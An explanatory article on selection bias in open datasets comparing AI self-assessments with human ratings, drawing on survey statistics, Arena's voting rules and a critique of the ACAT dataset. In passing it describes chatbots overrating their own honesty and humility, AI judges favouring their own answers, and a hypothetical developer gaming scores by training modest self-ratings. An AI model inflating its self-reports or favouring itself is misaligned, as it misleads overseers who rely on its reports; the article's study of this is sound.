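# Selection bias in open, continuously updated datasets of AI self-assessments and human ratings

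## What are these datasets, and who decides what goes into them?

Open datasets of AI self-assessments are public collections of records in which an AI system and a person each score the same conduct by that system. Anyone may add a record, and the maintainers recalculate the published figures as new records arrive. Researchers use the data to study whether AI systems describe themselves accurately. Volunteers choose what to test and what to submit, so the results depend on those choices as well as on the systems. The error these choices can introduce is called selection bias.

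A self-assessment is a score or description an AI system gives, when asked, of its own conduct or ability. A human rating is a score or preference a person gives after seeing what the system did. The gap is the self-assessment minus the human rating on the same scale, so a positive gap means the system rates itself higher than people do. A session is one run in which a system assesses itself and, in some designs, a person rates it.

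In an invented example, a volunteer asks a chatbot about tenancy law, then asks it to rate its own honesty from 0 to 100. It answers 88. She gives it 65 because she caught it citing a statute that does not exist. The record holds the chatbot's name and version, the date, the wording of the test, the two scores and the gap between them, +23. According to *Technical Documentation · ACAT v5.3* (2026), from the research project HumanAIOS, systems in the project's ACAT dataset score themselves in much this way on six dimensions, including truthfulness and humility, and outside researchers can contribute sessions.

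A single 23-point gap is hard to interpret because the volunteer may be strict or the topic unusually hard. Maintainers therefore publish averages over many records, either for one system or for all systems.

### The path of a record

Several people's decisions determine whether the volunteer's record counts towards an average. First, the developer releases the chatbot to the public and sets its price; volunteers will rarely test a system that only large companies can buy. The volunteer, whom these datasets call the contributor, then picks this chatbot over others, perhaps because she already uses it. She also decides whether to run a session and on what topic, and she might have found nothing wrong if she had asked for a soup recipe.

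The session then needs both the chatbot's self-assessment and a human rating. The chatbot may decline to score itself, depending on how its developer trained it. The rater, who is the contributor here but could be a second person, may close the window before giving a score. HumanAIOS's *How aware is this system?*, an early web form, let an AI agent submit its own scores through a web address with no person involved, which leaves no human rating to subtract.

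Under the rule called open submission, the contributor then decides for herself whether to submit the result. She may not bother, or she may run the test three times and send in the most striking result. The maintainers then accept or reject the record. They also filter out duplicates, spam and sessions that used an outdated wording of the test, sometimes long after accepting them. If the developer retires the chatbot or objects to the result, the maintainers decide whether the record stays public.

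Maintainers can see some of these losses much more easily than others. Suppose that volunteers run 1,000 sessions with a test and that 700 of them end with both scores. Contributors submit 200, the maintainers accept 180, the filters keep 160, and 150 are still public a year later. The submission rate, meaning the share of the relevant sessions that end up in the dataset, is 15%. The maintainers can account for the 50 records they rejected or removed, because those records reached them. They know nothing about the sessions that were never submitted, and usually don't know how many there were.

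A low submission rate does not by itself make the average wrong. If the 150 surviving sessions have the same mean gap as the full 1,000, the published figure is correct. In *Position*, a paper that applies survey methods to the data behind AI models, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) explain that selection bias arises when people's propensity to take part is correlated with what the survey measures. Their example is a health insurance survey whose organisers hand out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. People there are more likely to have insurance, so the survey overestimates coverage. The same bias would arise in a self-assessment dataset if volunteers who caught the chatbot in a falsehood were more likely to submit their sessions than those who noticed nothing.

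### The target population

Selection bias is a systematic difference between a published figure and the true figure for the target population, caused by which records enter the dataset. The target population is the full set of sessions, systems or people that the figure should describe. Until someone specifies that population, calling a figure biased has no definite meaning, because there is no true figure to compare it with.

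At least three targets are plausible for a self-assessment dataset. A regulator might care about all models on the market, each counted once. A member of the public might care about all conversations people have with AI systems, in which case a popular chatbot should count far more than an obscure one. The maintainers might only want to describe all sessions anyone has run with their test. The invented market below has three systems, and each system's gap is the same wherever anyone measures it.

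| System | Mean gap | Share of models | Share of conversations | Share of test sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +5 | one third | 80% | 20% |
| Y | +10 | one third | 15% | 20% |
| Z | +30 | one third | 5% | 60% |
| **Mean gap for this target** | | **+15** | **+7** | **+21** |

Suppose the dataset holds every session run with the test, and the maintainers publish a mean gap of +21. The figure is exactly right for the test sessions, but it is 6 points too high for the models on the market and 14 points too high for the conversations people have, because volunteers were curious about system Z, which most people do not use.

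Each target also has its own difficulties. Counting models requires deciding whether an older version of a chatbot is a separate model. Counting conversations is harder still, because users rarely ask a chatbot to score itself after an ordinary conversation, so this target refers to scores the test would have produced if someone had run it. Test sessions are the easiest to reach but probably the least interesting to an outsider. Survey researchers have not settled on a target population for AI data either. In a footnote, Eckman and colleagues leave open whether "population" means the people who regularly use a model or the people it affects.

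### Other ways for a figure to be wrong

Random sampling error comes from which sessions happen to be in a sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of 100 randomly drawn sessions will usually fall within about 4 points of the true mean, and the mean of 10,000 within about 0.4. Selection bias does not shrink as the sample grows. In the invented market, ten thousand more sessions from the same volunteers would narrow the margin of error around +21, but the average for ordinary conversations would still be +7.

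Poor measurement is a separate problem from selection bias, and it would persist even if the dataset included every session in the target population. The chatbot's 88 and the volunteer's 65 may both be sincere scores, but for different things, if "honesty" in the prompt covers intent and the volunteer is judging accuracy. Raters also take shortcuts. Eckman and colleagues describe respondents who pick the first reasonable option or give the same answer to every question, and they treat the accuracy of answers separately from who answers.

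Gaming means acting to improve a published result without improving what the result should measure. Unlike the other faults, it requires intent, and it can work through either selection or measurement. A developer's employee who submits only flattering sessions deliberately creates selection bias. A developer who trains a chatbot to give itself modest scores, without changing anything else about it, corrupts the measure but doesn't affect which records are selected. Most selection bias doesn't require such a motive, and volunteers who honestly submit whatever interests them can produce plenty of it.

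### How Arena collects and counts votes

There is little direct evidence on open self-assessment datasets. Much of what researchers know about selection in such data comes from survey statistics and from Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Arena was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. A visitor to the free website types any question, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. She votes for the better answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. The designers asked for a comparison because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply one grading scale consistently. Between April 2023 and January 2024, the site gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

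Arena loses records at much the same points as a self-assessment dataset does, but it publishes many of the rules. Developers decide which models to release, and Arena decides which of those to list. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an Arena policy from April, required a model to be generally available to the public and collect at least 1,000 votes before it appeared on the leaderboard. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restricts the list to first-party foundation models available to the global public. Developers may also test unreleased models privately on Arena. Arena can retire a model from the voting, for instance when its developer has released a newer one in the series.

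Visitors to Arena choose whether to vote and, according to its *FAQ*, can vote as often as they like. Votes count toward the ranking only if the models' names are hidden, which excludes votes on pairs that visitors pick by name. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes how Arena then filters the votes. In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes, and its filter for conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which removes under 4%. In September 2025, it added a filter for users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

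The same log contains a clear example of maintainers changing the mix of records. Ordinary one-to-one chats on the site used to produce no votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of them into battles between two randomly sampled models, and since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes, except when the user skips the choice. Arena reports that these battles lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding. A model that is good at coding could therefore rise in the ranking without changing. Arena also found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. This is a measurement error, and Arena now adjusts for it in the calculation.

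To turn votes into ratings, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each model has a single rating, *r*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. If A's rating is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. If B is also rated 1 above a third model, C, then A is 2 above C and should beat it about 88% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two. The computer searches for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. Adding the same number to every rating leaves these chances unchanged, so a model's rating on this system, called its Arena Score, only has meaning relative to other models'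 scores.

Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others and corrects for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. Chiang and colleagues explain that the scores then estimate what would result if every pair were equally common. Arena concludes that its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. This is a fair claim about how Arena selects pairs, because Arena knows those probabilities. The correction doesn't cover who visits the site or what they ask, because nobody knows those probabilities. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that the prompts might not reflect how people use AI models at work.

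Arena's published margins of error do not cover this problem either. Beside each model's rank, Arena gives a rank spread, which is the best and worst rank the model could have given the confidence intervals of all the scores. The spread reflects random error in the kind of votes Arena receives, so it does not account for any difference between voters and people who never vote.

### Where the likeness ends

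Arena is a useful comparison for self-assessment datasets because both depend on volunteers, on developers who control access to their models, and on maintainers who filter a growing dataset. Arena also has millions of votes and a public record of its rules, which makes the effects of these groups' choices easier to study. But its votes contain no self-assessments, so they can't be used to measure the gap between self-assessments and human ratings. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) comes closest, reporting that language models acting as judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose them, but choosing between two answers is a different task from rating oneself 88 out of 100 for honesty.

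Contributors to an open self-assessment dataset also have more control than Arena voters. Arena picks the two models and hides their names. The volunteer with the tenancy question picked her chatbot, knew what it was, and had read its score of 88 before she gave her own rating of 65. Self-selection is therefore probably a larger problem in her dataset than on Arena, though no one can tell from Arena's votes how much larger.

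Strict raters also affect her dataset more than they affect Arena. Arena asks people to compare two answers, so a rater's dislike of all chatbots doesn't change the result if it applies equally to both. In her dataset, if the same person rates a single chatbot 10 points lower than others would, the gap grows by 10 points.

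## How does self-selection change the measured gap?

If volunteers are more likely to submit a session after catching a chatbot in an error, the published mean gap will be too high. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Xiao-Li Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for this kind of error in any average taken over part of a population.

### The formula for the error

The error of a sample mean is the product of three factors:

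published mean − true mean = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Rho (ρ) is the correlation, across all sessions in the target population, between being in the dataset (1 if the session is included, 0 if not) and the size of the gap. It is positive if contributors favour sessions with large gaps, negative if they favour sessions with small ones, and zero if the gap has no bearing on what they submit.

Here f is the submission rate. The square root is 0 when contributors submit every session, 1 when they submit half, about 5 when they submit 4%, and about 32 when they submit one in a thousand. The same correlation therefore produces a much larger error in the measured gap when the dataset holds a small fraction of the sessions.

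The last factor, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of the gap across all sessions, including those that nobody submitted. If every session had the same gap, σ would be zero, and contributors' choice of sessions would not affect the measured gap.

To derive the formula, let R be the 1-or-0 mark and G the gap. The published mean is the average of R × G over all sessions, divided by f, the average of R. Subtracting the true mean of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the square root in the formula, √((1 − f)/f). These steps don't assume random sampling or a bell-shaped distribution, so the formula holds exactly for every dataset.

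Maintainers can't calculate ρ from their own records, because every session in the dataset has a mark of 1 and a correlation requires the mark to vary. They would need the gaps from the missing sessions, or the true mean from another source. Meng could calculate the correlation for an election poll only because officials later counted the votes.

### A worked example

Suppose volunteers run 10,000 sessions, half with a gap of 0 and half with a gap of 20, so the true mean gap is 10. They submit 2% of the sessions with no gap (100 records) and 6% of the sessions with a gap of 20 (300 records). The mean gap in these 400 records is 15. The standard 95% confidence interval, which assumes a random sample, is about 14.2 to 15.8.

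Here f is 0.04, so the square root is √24, or about 4.9. The standard deviation is 10, because every gap is 10 points from the true mean. An error of 5 points requires a correlation of 5 / (4.9 × 10), or about 0.10. Researchers would usually call that correlation weak, and it comes from a difference of only four percentage points between the two submission rates.

The error is easier to grasp as an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn records whose mean would typically be off by as much. The mean of *n* random records is typically off by about σ/√*n*. Setting 10/√*n* equal to 5 gives *n* = 4, so the 400 volunteered records are about as accurate as 4 random ones.

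Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce the selection bias. In the table below, the two submission rates stay at 2% and 6%, and only the number of sessions that volunteers run changes.

| Sessions run | Records submitted | Published mean | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 15 | 9.0 to 21.0 | about 4 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 15 | 14.2 to 15.8 | about 4 |
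| 100,000 | 4,000 | 15 | 14.7 to 15.3 | about 4 |

The error is 5 points in every row. The interval is wide enough to include the true mean of 10 with 8 records, but too narrow to include it with 4,000. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

A higher submission rate doesn't necessarily help either. If all contributors became ten times as likely to submit, the rates would be 20% and 60%, and the dataset would hold 4,000 of the original 10,000 sessions. The mean would still be 15, because a session with a gap of 20 would still be three times as likely to be submitted. In the formula, the square root falls to about 1.2, but the correlation rises to about 0.41 and cancels the improvement. Bringing the two rates closer together would help. At 50% and 54%, the published mean would be about 10.4.

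### Elections and vaccine surveys

The best evidence on the size of these correlations comes from surveys of people, whose results can sometimes be checked later against an official count. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and saying so to the pollster. He calculated that, with this correlation, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

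*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the exercise for the 2024 election with a survey of 60,000 adults. The organisers had picked respondents to resemble the adult population, but too few of them were Trump voters. State samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but their effective sizes all fell between 12 and 22, the same pattern as in the table above. The survey covered a similar share of voters in each state, so the larger samples were hardly more informative than the smaller ones. Part of the error arose because not all adults vote, but a correlation of −0.0030 remained after Chooi allowed for turnout.

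*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 doses. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14 points. Even if the official counts were off by 5%, these errors would still be at least 14 and 11 points. A much smaller survey by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per wave, was off by about 4 points in mid-May, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

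Bradley and colleagues estimated that in April the Facebook survey's weekly 250,000 responses had an effective sample size below 10. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. There are about 250 million American adults, so the fraction who responded, f, is about 0.001, and √((1 − f)/f) is about 32. When half of adults have had a vaccine dose, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is 0.5. A correlation of 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated then produces an error of 32 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points.

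The small survey did better largely because of how it recruited people. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. The Facebook survey could only reach active Facebook users, and it under-represented by nearly 20 points people without a college degree, who were less likely to report being vaccinated. This under-representation can't be the whole explanation, since the Census Bureau adjusted its results for education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May.

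Both of the large surveys invited people at random from a list, so their errors came mainly from who was missing from the list and who ignored the invitation. An open self-assessment dataset has no list or invitations, so it lacks even the protection of random selection. The identity still holds exactly because it is algebra, but the surveys' values of ρ describe how Americans respond to pollsters and may be a poor guide to how volunteers choose chatbot sessions. The correlation in an open dataset could be smaller or larger.

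### An objection from the survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, disputed an earlier version of the vaccine study in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that their survey overestimated uptake, but argued that the effective sample size measures only how well a survey estimates a single average, while they had designed theirs to compare places and follow changes. They simulated how large a random national sample would need to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did in late March 2021. It would need nearly 4,000 people, compared with the effective sample size of 20 that the earlier version gave for the national average.

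If volunteers inflate every chatbot's gap by 5 points, a ranking of chatbots by gap is still correct. But the inflation has to be similar for each chatbot, which is doubtful if one attracts fans and another attracts people looking for faults. Bradley and colleagues compared the survey's state rankings with the official ones, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The agreement was 0.31 in March and 0.78 in May, when the differences between states had become larger.

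Reinhart and Tibshirani also pointed out that the identity describes selection only if the recorded answers are accurate, as Meng had already stated. They imagine an interviewer who visits a random sample and is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. If the true share is 50%, the survey is 50 points off, and anyone who puts that error into the formula will find a large "selection" effect where there is none. In their opposite case, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and answer no, so the survey gives the correct 50% by accident.

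If an outside study found a mean gap of 10 and an open dataset reported 15, the difference might come from selection, stricter raters or a different prompt. More records would not show which. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) analyses rankings produced by an AI judge. It reports that GPT-4 systematically favoured models from its own provider, and that collecting more of its verdicts would not remove this bias.

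### Selecting on the self-assessment, the rating or the gap

Contributors may decide whether to submit based on either score or on the difference between them. The error in the mean gap is the error in the mean self-assessment minus the error in the mean human rating. The invented figures below show how different submission habits could change the measured gap for a chatbot whose true mean gap is +10.

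| Sessions that contributors favour | Mean self-assessment | Mean human rating | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| The chatbot praised itself | 86 | 70 | +16 |
| The person was disappointed | 80 | 62 | +18 |
| The chatbot overrated itself | 84 | 64 | +20 |
| Both scores were high | 86 | 76 | +10 |

A contributor selects on the self-assessment if, for example, she submits a session because the chatbot gave itself 100 out of 100. This raises the average self-assessment, and the gap rises with it unless the human ratings rise too. If a chatbot gives itself nearly the same score every time, selecting on that score can't distort the average much.

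A contributor who submits a conversation because it annoyed or delighted her is selecting on the human rating. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that users of commercial chatbots do the same when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down because something pleased them or, far more often, because something went wrong. To see how much this could matter, they took a public dataset of scored AI answers and simulated users who were more likely to respond to some answers than to others. The plain average of the simulated feedback missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the strength of the selection. Because they wrote the users' habits into the simulation, it shows how large the error would be if people behaved that way, not whether they do.

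If annoyance leads contributors to submit their worst conversations, human ratings will be too low and the gap too high. If delight leads them to submit their best, the gap will be too low. If they submit both equally, the mean gap may be about right, but the dataset will make chatbots look more erratic than they are.

A contributor can select on the gap only if she sees both scores before deciding whether to submit. The tenancy volunteer saw both the chatbot's 88 and her own 65. If the test had hidden the chatbot's score until she submitted hers, she could still have decided based on her disappointment, but not on the 23-point difference.

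The last row of the table shows that the mean gap can be correct even when both means are wrong. Contributors who like to show off impressive sessions would inflate both scores by 6 points and leave the gap unchanged. A researcher could then trust the published gap but badly overestimate how highly people rate the chatbot.

### A correlation that selection creates

Researchers may also want to know whether a chatbot scores itself higher in the sessions that people rate higher. Selection can make the answer misleading even when the measured mean gap is exactly right.

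Suppose that in 1,000 sessions each score is either 60 or 90, and the two scores are unrelated. Contributors find a session surprising when the scores disagree. They submit 40% of the surprising sessions and 10% of the others.

| Self-assessment | Human rating | Sessions run | Records submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 250 | 25 |
| 90 | 60 | 250 | 100 |
| 60 | 90 | 250 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 250 | 25 |

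Across all the sessions, the chance of a human rating of 90 is 50% whatever score the chatbot gave itself. Among the submitted records, it is 20% when the chatbot gave itself 90 and 80% when it gave itself 60, and the correlation between the two scores is −0.6. This correlation comes entirely from which sessions contributors chose to submit, though an analyst could wrongly conclude that chatbots do worst when they are most confident. Statisticians call this collider bias, because the two scores are unrelated but both affect whether a session gets into the data. The mean gap is zero in both the full set of sessions and the submitted records, so checking it would not reveal the bias.

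If only overconfidence surprises people, self-selection distorts both the correlation between the two ratings and the mean gap. Suppose contributors submit 40% of the sessions in which the chatbot gave itself 90 and the person gave it 60, and 10% of all the others. The measured correlation is then −0.3, and the measured mean gap is about +13, although the true mean gap is zero.

Maintainers can create the opposite bias by treating large gaps as probable errors and removing most of them. If the remaining dataset contains 10% of the sessions with disagreement and 40% of those with agreement, the correlation becomes +0.6, and the chatbot's self-assessments would appear fairly accurate.

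In real data, the chatbot's self-scores and the human ratings are unlikely to be completely unrelated. Eckman and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people who label data tend to trust a suggested answer if they see one first. A rater who has just read that the chatbot gives itself 88 may therefore choose a score closer to 88. That would produce a positive correlation across all sessions, but contributors' preference for submitting surprising sessions could hide it in the dataset.

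### False trends

A change in the average gap over time may reflect a change in who was contributing, though readers will naturally attribute it to changes in the AI systems.

A hypothetical dataset has two groups of contributors. Experienced testers look for weaknesses, and their sessions have an average gap of 20. Casual users ask ordinary questions, and their sessions average 5. At launch the testers supply 80% of submissions, so the mean gap is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5, or 17. Later the project attracts wider attention and the testers' share drops to 20%, which lowers the mean to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8. The gap appears to have more than halved, though no model changed and neither group changed its behaviour.

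A running average over all records to date would show the same false trend, but more gradually. If the testers' share fell from 80% to 60%, 40% and then 20% over four months with equal numbers of submissions, the monthly means would be 17, 14, 11 and 8, while the running averages would be 17, 15.5, 14 and 12.5. Plotting the groups separately would show two flat lines at 20 and 5, if the maintainers had recorded each submitter's group.

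The Facebook survey's designers defended its trends by arguing that its bias changed only slowly. A survey that is always 5 points too high still gives the right change from one month to the next. Bradley and colleagues replied, in effect, that the bias was not constant, since the survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 points in May. But Reinhart and Tibshirani showed with a simple model that the error can grow without any change in who responds.

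The model divides the population into two equal groups. People in the keener group are twice as likely to be vaccinated and four times as likely to answer the survey, so they make up 80% of respondents. When 20% of the keener group and 10% of the other group are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey shows 18%. When those rates reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey shows 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12 even though no one's willingness to respond has changed. The survey detects a real rise but overstates it as 54 points instead of 45.

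Errors can change direction over time. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, which compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures for adults under 60, found that seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated uptake, while most of the later ones overestimated it. Comparing an early survey with a late one would therefore probably have exaggerated the increase in uptake.

Bias is more likely to stay steady in the Facebook survey than in an open dataset. Facebook invited a new random sample of its users every day, which gave the pool of respondents some continuity. The contributors to an open dataset might all arrive in the week after a newspaper article and be gone a month later.

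### Why a stable average proves little

A stable published mean can be wrong by the same amount every month. In the worked example, the mean would settle at 15 and stay there for as long as contributors submitted 2% of one kind of session and 6% of the other. Maintainers may take this stability as a sign that the mean is reliable, but it shows only that random error has become small.

New records also move a running average less as the dataset grows. If 10,000 records have a mean of 15 and the next 100 have a mean of 30, the published mean rises only to about 15.15. A reader who looks only at the overall mean could easily miss a drastic change in the chatbots or the contributors in the latest batch.

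A change in who submits can also offset a real improvement in calibration, leaving the published average unchanged. Suppose experienced testers supply 40% of submissions, and the average gaps are again 20 points for them and 5 for other contributors. The mean gap is 11. Developers then release better-calibrated models that cut every gap by 3 points, to 17 and 2, while the testers' share rises to 60%. The new mean is 0.6 × 17 + 0.4 × 2, which is again 11.

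## What have open and researcher-run comparisons found?

ACAT, a small dataset run by HumanAIOS, is the only open collection of AI self-assessments with much public documentation. HumanAIOS acknowledged in April 2026 that no independent lab had replicated its findings. It also said that the sessions were collected by a small pool of researchers, whose access and interests determined which AI providers appear in the data. ACAT is therefore weak evidence about AI systems in general, but it shows how hard it can be to tell what an open dataset has measured. Studies in which researchers chose the models and prompts are more informative, and most have found that a model's description of itself poorly predicts its behaviour.

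### ACAT's two self-ratings

An ACAT session has three phases. In the first, the system scores itself from 0 to 100 on each of six dimensions, for a maximum total of 600. HumanAIOS has added five more dimensions, including power-seeking, which don't count towards the main result. The project describes the second phase in two different ways. In its technical documentation, a researcher gives the system a set of standard tasks and scores its behaviour on the same six dimensions. HumanAIOS's plain-language guide, *How ACAT measures the gap*, instead describes giving the system information about how AI systems behave under observation. In the third phase, the system scores itself again.

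The main result is the Learning Index, which is the second self-rating total divided by the first. A system that gives itself 480 and then 414 has an index of about 0.86.

HumanAIOS does not publish the researchers' ratings from the second phase. It reports that researchers agreed fairly well with each other (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and that systems overstated their humility more than any other quality, but it gives no average ratings. Anyone who downloads the data can compare two self-ratings, but not a self-rating with a human rating. On its *Observatory*, a page of live charts, HumanAIOS nevertheless labels the third phase "observed performance". It notes on the same page that the scores have not been validated against external tests of behaviour.

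A high Learning Index does not mean that a system rates itself accurately. Suppose people would give a chatbot 300 out of 600, and it gives itself 480 both before and after reading that AI systems tend to overrate themselves. Its index is 1.0, which HumanAIOS describes in the guide as "perfect calibration". Suppose people would give a second chatbot 480, and it gives itself 480 before the reading and 414 after. Its index of 0.86 counts as overestimation, although its first rating was accurate. In *Lasting Light AI*, HumanAIOS's description of the project's code, an index of 1.0 means only "no change", which is all the ratio can establish.

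HumanAIOS has also treated a large drop in a model's score as a good sign, although the guide treats it as a bad one. In April, its home page, *The gap between what AI says and what it does*, ranked Anthropic's models above those of OpenAI and Google because they showed "stronger post-calibration self-correction".

HumanAIOS has published one direct comparison between a self-rating and a rating by people. An early page reported that Google's Gemini rated itself 560 out of 600, while the team scored it near 267 after analysing its behaviour, a gap of 293 points, or about 49 per dimension. The comparison covers only one system, scored by the people who built the test, and HumanAIOS warned that it did not verify self-ratings submitted this way.

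### The April 2026 discrepancy

On 13 April 2026, HumanAIOS posted a notice that the figures on its website did not match the dataset it had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

| | Website | Published file |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 630 | 598 |
| First self-ratings | 517 | 450 |
| Pairs with a Learning Index | 308 | 148 |
| Mean Learning Index | 0.8632 | 0.9542 |

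Systems lowered their scores by an average of about 14% on the website, but by less than 5% in the published file.

HumanAIOS explained that the website counts only pairs that used a recent wording of the test under "clean, unanchored" conditions, while the published file includes all pairs. Filtering can't explain the whole difference, because the website's filtered set is larger than the file. At least 160 of the website's pairs must be missing from the file.

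If the 148 published pairs were all among the website's 308, the average of the other 160 would follow from the two means:

(308 × 0.8632 − 148 × 0.9542) / 160 ≈ 0.78

The drop in the unpublished pairs would then be 22%, nearly five times the drop in the published ones. If the filter excluded some of the 148, the website would hold more than 160 unpublished pairs, and their average would depend on which ones it excluded. Either way, an outside researcher with the file would reach a different conclusion from a reader of the website, because of which records were public in April.

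The figure of 308 is also somewhat doubtful. In the published file, subtracting the 450 first self-ratings from the 598 records leaves 148, which matches the number of pairs, as expected if each second rating has its own row. The same subtraction for the website leaves 113 records, far too few for 308 second ratings unless the website stores them differently. HumanAIOS labels 308 as an internal working figure that it has not yet verified.

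Many sessions also have no second rating that counts. The published file has a third as many pairs as first self-ratings, and the website has about 60% as many. Some contributors may have stopped after the first phase, and the filter may have removed other pairs. If contributors were more likely to finish when the chatbot's first answer looked inflated, the mean index would be based on an unrepresentative set of sessions.

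### A score that can only fall

ACAT's web form does not allow the second total to exceed the first. In an early version of the form, HumanAIOS's *Assessment Protocol*, the project justified this rule to participants by saying that if the data they had just read was meaningful, their new scores should reflect it. In a later version, also titled *Assessment Protocol*, software adjusts any second rating that is too high.

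This rule caps the index at 1, so random variation alone can produce a mean below 1, and such a mean is not evidence of overconfidence. Suppose every system first gives itself 500, and its second total is equally likely to be 450 or 550. The systems have no tendency to lower their scores, so the average index should be 1.0. But the form cuts each 550 to 500, so half the sessions have an index of 0.9, half have 1.0, and the average is 0.95. That is close to the mean in the published file, but it doesn't prove that ACAT's result is noise. Random swings would need to be about 27% in each direction to produce the website's 0.86.

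HumanAIOS does not seem to have applied the rule to every record. In its *Behavioral Calibration Observatory*, 15 of the 308 pairs (4.9%) have an index above 1.0. These pairs may predate the rule, or contributors may have sent them directly to the database, which the project also allows. The later form automatically flags second totals that exceed the first, though its own limit should prevent them.

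Participants also read the project's conclusions before they rate themselves again. In both versions of the form, HumanAIOS tells them that AI systems rate themselves above their demonstrated performance, that people give themselves lower scores than AI systems do, and that most systems correct downward. In the earlier version, HumanAIOS also told them that any score above 80 requires strong evidence. A language model that follows instructions well would probably lower its scores after reading this, even if its first ratings were accurate.

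The first rating may not be blind either. The form stays locked until the participant has scrolled through the whole protocol, which includes these conclusions, so an AI agent that reads the page itself would see them before giving any scores. In the later version, a contributor can avoid this by copying only the first prompt into a chat with the system.

The HumanAIOS project reports that when it put average scores into the prompt for the second rating, systems moved their ratings towards those averages. It has since replaced the numbers with general statements, but these still suggest lower scores.

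The Learning Index is probably best understood as a measure of how far a system lowers its self-rating after someone tells it that such ratings are too high. It does not measure the gap between a self-assessment and a human rating. It could still help identify systems that may be stubborn because they never change their answers, or suggestible because they always do.

### The claim of stability, and changes since April

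HumanAIOS reports that the mean index has stayed within 0.012 of 0.8632 since the dataset reached about 150 pairs, and suggests that the figure is becoming stable. If this is accurate, later pairs were similar on average to the first 150. But as the previous section explained, stability doesn't show that either group represents AI systems or their users. The published file has nearly the same number of pairs, 148, but its mean is 0.09 higher. That difference is more than seven times the variation HumanAIOS claims, so the mean of a sample this size depends heavily on which pairs it includes.

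It is also unclear whether the website's figures were changing as records arrived. An earlier copy of the documentation, also from HumanAIOS, gives the same mean, 0.8632, for 307 pairs. Adding one pair would leave the first four decimals unchanged only if its index was very close to the average. The planned repairs listed in the project's April notice included replacing a "hardcoded fallback" with the live count.

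HumanAIOS aimed to resolve the discrepancy by 21 April. In late May, its code page, *Lasting Light AI*, still listed 630 records, 308 pairs and a mean of 0.8632, figures it had elsewhere dated to 23 March. By June, its home page, *The gap between what AI says and what it does*, showed neither the counts nor the notice. The page still listed "systemic overestimation" as a finding and now described the differences between providers as a "signature" rather than a ranking.

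HumanAIOS adapted the test to run in Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, to check whether the same results appear outside its own software. It committed in advance to treating any mismatch as a sign that its own software, rather than the models, might explain its findings. As of 22 April, it had collected no data with Inspect.

ACAT's averages may also depend on which systems take part. HumanAIOS tells participants that first self-ratings have fallen over time as more diverse systems joined, and that systems with long exposure to ACAT rate themselves lower than newcomers. The average could therefore fall without any change in the models if a growing share of submissions came from systems that already know the test.

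There seems to be no other open-submission dataset that pairs AI self-assessments with human ratings, and ACAT's public data contain only the self-assessments. The most similar dataset is OpenEval, a repository to which anyone can contribute AI benchmark results. It stores test questions, models' responses and statistics on each question, so it could help researchers study open contribution, but it is not a collection of self-assessments.

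### A study with a chosen sample

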